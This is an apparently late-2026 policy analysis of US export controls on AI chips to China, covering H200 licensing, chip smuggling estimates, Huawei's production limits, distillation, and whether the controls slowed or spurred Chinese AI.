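Washington approved ten Chinese buyers. Each can buy up to 100,000 H200s, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Together they could buy a million, about 20 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let Switzerland import over three years.

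### What Beijing let in

Brookings reports that by mid-May 2026 Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies because Beijing objected. Trump said this was because the Chinese "want to try and develop their own." The first chips shipped that summer. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers for training but should prefer Chinese processors for running models. According to James, most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

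In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China, about 2% of its reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion. Two people told Reuters that some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 a chip, which is probably too low, that many would be worth $12 billion, yet Nvidia's licensed sales up to October came to less than $3.5 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sold, or many came through other channels, or the count is wrong.

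On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang had resigned on 12 November over personal conduct that included a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, and Congress was investigating chip smuggling, so political risk is a plausible explanation. Beijing's import limits are another. Huang returned on 23 November, but shipments were still stopped two days later, according to ChinaTechNews's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026). As of 5 December, Nvidia had not announced that they would resume.

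### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

The argument for selling is that it keeps Chinese developers on Nvidia's chips. Developers write programs for these chips with Nvidia's CUDA tools, and would have to rewrite and retune much of that work to move to Huawei's chips. They have little reason to switch as long as they can buy Nvidia's. Huawei then loses revenue it could have spent on developing better chips, and Nvidia earns money for research. Huang argued that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow, in remarks prepared for Congress on 1 December and quoted in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

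Opponents answer that China will try to replace American chips whatever Washington sells it, so sales only give Chinese developers computing power they lack. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment. Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both have a commercial interest, since Huang sells the chips and Amodei competes with Chinese developers. Both also want American leadership, as does the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, who opened Huang's hearing on 3 December by calling for the preservation of American "sovereignty and dominance" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

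Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, much as Huang would predict. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that needs no license, worth over $35 billion at list prices.

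But Beijing had the final say over the companies. It rationed the H200, letting some in for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and tried to reserve the work of running models for Chinese suppliers. That policy lets Huawei keep much of its market while Chinese developers still get some of the computing power they most need, which is close to what opponents of the sales had warned about. The harm was limited mainly because Beijing let in so few of the chips.

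Beijing's caution also suggests that China could become dependent on American chips. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, argues that large H200 purchases could slow the adoption of Chinese chips and give developers less reason to adapt their software to them. Chinese officials apparently feared this effect, which Huang was counting on, and they had the power to prevent it.

The claim about research money is weaker. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development and $19.7 billion buying back shares, so it does not need Chinese sales to pay for its next chip. The argument would be stronger if China became the $50 billion market that Huang described in 2025, but Beijing shows little sign of allowing that.

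### Controls as bargaining material

The H20 reversal is the clearest case of bargaining. The government relaxed the control during trade talks without publishing a new assessment of what China could do with the chip, and two cabinet members described the move as part of a deal. It is less certain that officials imposed the control to bargain with it. They did so five days after China's first rare-earth restrictions, but they had been considering limits on the H20 since DeepSeek's success in January.

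The H200 decision is more ambiguous. It followed both the summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, and the argument about dependence was a reason to sell even without a concession from China. Washington also kept Blackwell out of the arrangement, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that chip controls were not a major topic when Trump and Xi met again in May 2026. Six months later, BIS tightened the rules on rented chips.

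The payments raised little revenue. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of chips yields at most about $600 million, though the administration may have expected far more when it set the terms. The licenses were also a weaker concession to Beijing than Washington seems to have assumed, because Chinese officials did not want many of the chips. This was partly due to the H20 episode, which Brookings argues taught them that Washington would cut off any chip that Chinese companies learned to use well. Threatening to stop supply is therefore useful in negotiations but undermines the goal of keeping China dependent on US chips, because it gives Chinese buyers a reason to find another supplier.

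## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have left China with far less computing power than it could otherwise have bought, yet its best AI models are only some months behind the American ones. Supporters cite the lack of computing power and critics cite the small gap between models, partly because the debate mixes four questions: what chips Chinese companies can buy, what chips China can make, how good its models are, and what the controls cost American companies. Nobody can fully answer any of these, because that would require observing a China that had never faced controls and comparing it with today's.

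### What Chinese companies can buy

The January 2026 decision to consider H200 sales sharply improved China's access on paper. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that it cut the gap in total processing performance (TPP) from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. But Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

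Smugglers have brought in many more chips than that. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, measures them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. (An H200 counts as one.) Its central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

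The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and news investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, and Epoch AI assumes that such cases reveal between 10% and 80% of the total. It also separately estimated the total from the number of sellers in China and the volumes they handle. The two methods gave reassuringly close results, about 530,000 and 700,000, though some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

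The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the power they draw, have been smuggled into China (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*). The estimate is based on the firm's own model of where every AI chip goes. An H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so 1.5 gigawatts would run more than a million of them. That is above Epoch AI's central estimate but within its range, and the SemiAnalysis figure presumably includes chips smuggled in 2026.

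The firm later published some of its evidence in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which found that China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. The mismatch alone doesn't prove smuggling, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went next, so an ordinary server that travels through Malaysia produces the same discrepancy. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Licensed sales can't account for much of it, since 40,000 H200s would fill only 5,000 servers, worth about $2 billion at those prices.

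The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025, and that an Nvidia audit could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of the chips. US authorities are investigating, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Bonifacic's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (2026) reports that Bloomberg found a rack of restricted chips at a Chinese data center and traced it to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Gigabyte replied that it had sent the rack to Malaysia as a licensed sample (Voltgrid News, *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample*, 2026). Nobody has confirmed how the rack reached Shanghai.

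Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied for years that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but he conceded it to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he still maintained Nvidia had complied with the controls. His admission confirms that smuggling happens, but he gave no figure for its scale.

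Chinese companies also rent chips that stay abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The legal purchases that the controls prevented are larger still. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If Chinese companies could buy a tenth of that, they would gain 2.3 million in one year, more than the roughly 2 million China had in total at the end of 2025. Prices also show that supply falls well short of demand. Ten days before the November rule on renting, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that both rented chips and those legal to sell in China were running short, and that a rack of B300s cost $2.8 million on the black market.

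### Finding chips after the sale

BIS has few people and old technology for checking where chips go. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) says this would not fully fix these problems. The paper therefore favors checks that chipmakers or independent auditors could carry out, although BIS has no system yet for accrediting auditors.

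One proposal is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometres away. Servers in several cities can narrow the area further. Nvidia plans to require location checks from cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). CSET estimates the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China.

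Such checks can't find a chip that is switched off in a warehouse. They also don't show who is using a chip that is where it should be, so enforcing the new limits on renting would also require audits of how much computing power a cloud company supplies to each customer. Inspectors can visit in person, but this is expensive, and prosecutors allege that smugglers deceived inspectors in a case involving staff of the server maker Super Micro. Avellar and Grunewald argue that an imperfect check is still useful if it makes evasion more expensive.

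### What China can make

China's own production is where the evidence for the controls is strongest. Huawei is the country's leading designer of AI chips, and Epoch AI compares its expected output in 2026 with Nvidia's:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 4-bit operations per second, current chip | 2,000 trillion (Ascend 950) | 13,500 trillion (B300) |
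| Transistors per mm², leading process | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does about a seventh as much computing on average, so Huawei's total computing power is under 4% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, also puts the share at 4% for 2026, although it assumes Huawei makes 2 million chips. It projects that the share will fall to 2% in 2027 as Nvidia's chips improve.

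These percentages leave out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, and American companies other than Nvidia. They also cover only arithmetic performance. Huawei's Ascend 950DT may equal the B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more than arithmetic for running many models. But Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips probably fall further short in practice than their specifications suggest.

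Chipmaking equipment limits how good each chip can be. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, has no EUV machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slow and costly. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at roughly the five-nanometre level until at least the end of the decade.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Because of the shortage, Huawei has designed half of the 1.5 million chips it will make this year to use slower memory. Of the rest, about 430,000 depend on the stockpile and on HBM smuggled in 2025, 80,000 on other smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 on HBM made in China.

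Some of the processors were foreign too. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* attributes much of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 to a stockpile of dies from TSMC. Chinese brands' share of China's AI chip market is therefore a poor measure of self-sufficiency. That share also rises whenever Nvidia stops selling to China, even if Chinese buyers end up with fewer chips in total.

Without any controls, Huawei could have had TSMC make its newest designs and bought Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for them. Huawei had already lost access to TSMC before October 2022, because of restrictions aimed at it in 2020. The HBM shortage is easier to attribute to one rule, since Huawei depended on foreign memory and American restrictions closed the legal supply. But the effect may fade. Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and Epoch AI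 expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Even if China expands HBM production eighteenfold by the end of 2030, however, Huawei's output that year would reach only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

Compared with the United States, China is much shorter of advanced chips than of data centers to put them in. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. In a comparison published on 6 November, Epoch AI put this at about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger uses 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, well above the 1.3 kilowatts that an H100 itself needs, but China can supply the electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity of all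 kinds in China, against 56 in the United States.

### Why China's models are close behind

As of early December 2026, the strongest public models are American, the best Chinese ones trail them by some months, and American developers have stronger models that they haven't released. Everlyn and colleagues therefore slightly overstate China's position when they place it "at the frontier of the global model race", citing GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download.

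But the lag is less than a year, which is shorter than one might expect from the gap in computing power. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a developer with a third as much computing power as its rival would reach that level a year later, and one with a tenth as much about two years later. At the end of 2025, a single American developer, xAI, had about as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China.

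DeepSeek's efficiency is part of the explanation. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, is divided into many "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. The model has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for any one token, so the arithmetic costs about a twentieth of what it would if every weight took part. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers to speed it up. It reported that the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or less than two months on its 2,048 chips. (The widely quoted cost of under $6 million covers that run but not the research and failed experiments before it.)

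But those chips were H800s, which were as powerful as H100s and legal to sell under the 2022 rule. V3 is therefore stronger evidence of a large gap in that rule than evidence that advanced chips don't matter. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American developers can use them on larger clusters. Efficiency helps a developer with few chips produce one good model, but a rival with more chips can still run more experiments and serve more users.

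Chinese developers kept getting Nvidia chips after 2023. They legally imported about $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to some 220,000 H100s, and rented or smuggled other chips. Grunewald cites financing filings that indicate Moonshot, which develops Kimi, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes this.

Huawei's chips have played a smaller part in training. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them with Huawei engineers on site, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, is optimized for Huawei's chips, but a model can run well on chips that weren't used to train it. Cunningham examines this and similar announcements in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Training on Chinese chips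 is possible but has drawbacks, and in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to do it when they can't get Western chips. They prefer Western chips because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented.

Chinese developers can also use distillation, in which they send a stronger American model large numbers of questions and train their own model to imitate the answers. This lets them avoid much of the costly trial and error that produced those answers. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that one US official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several.

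No public evidence separates these causes well. The H800s probably matter most for the models of 2024 and early 2025, while rented chips, smuggled chips and distillation probably matter most for those of 2026. If distillation matters as much as the official believes, the short lag understates how far the controls have weakened China's ability to advance independently, because a developer who mainly copies has trouble taking the lead. Access to chips is not enough to produce the best models. European developers could buy any chip Nvidia made, but the best open models are Chinese. China's engineers and companies would probably have produced strong models under any rules, and with more chips they might have caught up with the US.

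### What the controls cost American companies

Nvidia's lost sales in China are an upper limit on the cost, because it can often sell the chips to other customers instead. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, was an exception. But factories and memory suppliers generally can't keep up with demand. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia, which buys about half of the world's HBM, is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip because supply is tight and prices are rising.

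The November rule on renting has added new costs. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since then. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Super Micro have told customers in Southeast Asia they can't ship servers already on order, and that banks have suspended loans. Some of that business will resume if BIS grants licenses, and some of the losses will fall on Asian data center owners.

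Patel and colleagues, who support some restrictions, defend letting Chinese developers rent chips located outside China. They argue that American companies earn the profits and that Washington can watch what the developers do and cut them off almost instantly. This is a serious alternative to selling the chips, which no one can switch off once they are in China. But Washington can watch only the customers whom cloud companies identify, and a model trained on rented chips remains in China after the rental ends.

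The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank and prominent critic of broad controls, is more concerned about the long run, arguing that lost Chinese sales shrink research budgets and hand customers to Huawei. Nvidia can do without the money for now, but a smaller supplier, or Nvidia in a slump, would have less to spare. Losing customers could also lead to further losses, because developers who push chips to their limits expose flaws that the maker can then fix. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could improve Huawei's software the way American developers improved Nvidia's, but judges that this process has barely begun.

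### Did the controls backfire?

Some critics go further and say the controls have strengthened Chinese AI. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) offer the most careful evidence for a related idea in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They tracked how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub forked software projects, meaning copied them in order to change them. Around major US policy events, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 a week per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The difference was largest around export controls on chips. After 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save computing power.

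The increase is modest, equal to one extra Chinese fork per project every seven weeks. Jin and colleagues call it an association, and it could have other causes. New models come out every few weeks, so some releases will fall near a policy event, and interest in language models may have been growing faster in China anyway. Comparing the two countries removes influences that affected both equally, but not those specific to China. A fork also takes only one click, so it shows that a developer was interested, not that a better model resulted. Openness may have helped Chinese AI spread, as Jin and colleagues argue, without making up for missing chips.

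*China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* makes a similar argument about the chip industry, saying that the American effort "backfired" when Beijing ordered new state-funded data centers to use domestic chips. Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before 2022. Jin and colleagues find that the Five-Year Plans that began in 2016 and 2021 listed it as a national priority, and the 2015 industrial plan *Made in China 2025* set targets for domestic chips.

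That reply is right about the government but less convincing about companies. Whatever the government planned, Alibaba and ByteDance had little reason to buy inferior chips until the controls, and later the reversals over the H20, gave them one. So the controls probably increased demand for Huawei's chips, but they also deprived Huawei of the machines and memory it needs to meet that demand. So far, the second effect has been much larger. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are more about AI and the computing power it needs than about semiconductors. By that standard, Huawei's growing orders would count as a failure of the controls only if they gave China more computing power than American chips would have.

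On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not offering them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, so Chinese developers could keep giving models away. The draft resembles the American controls, but it may also draw on China's earlier restrictions. China added content-recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports in August 2020, when Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business.
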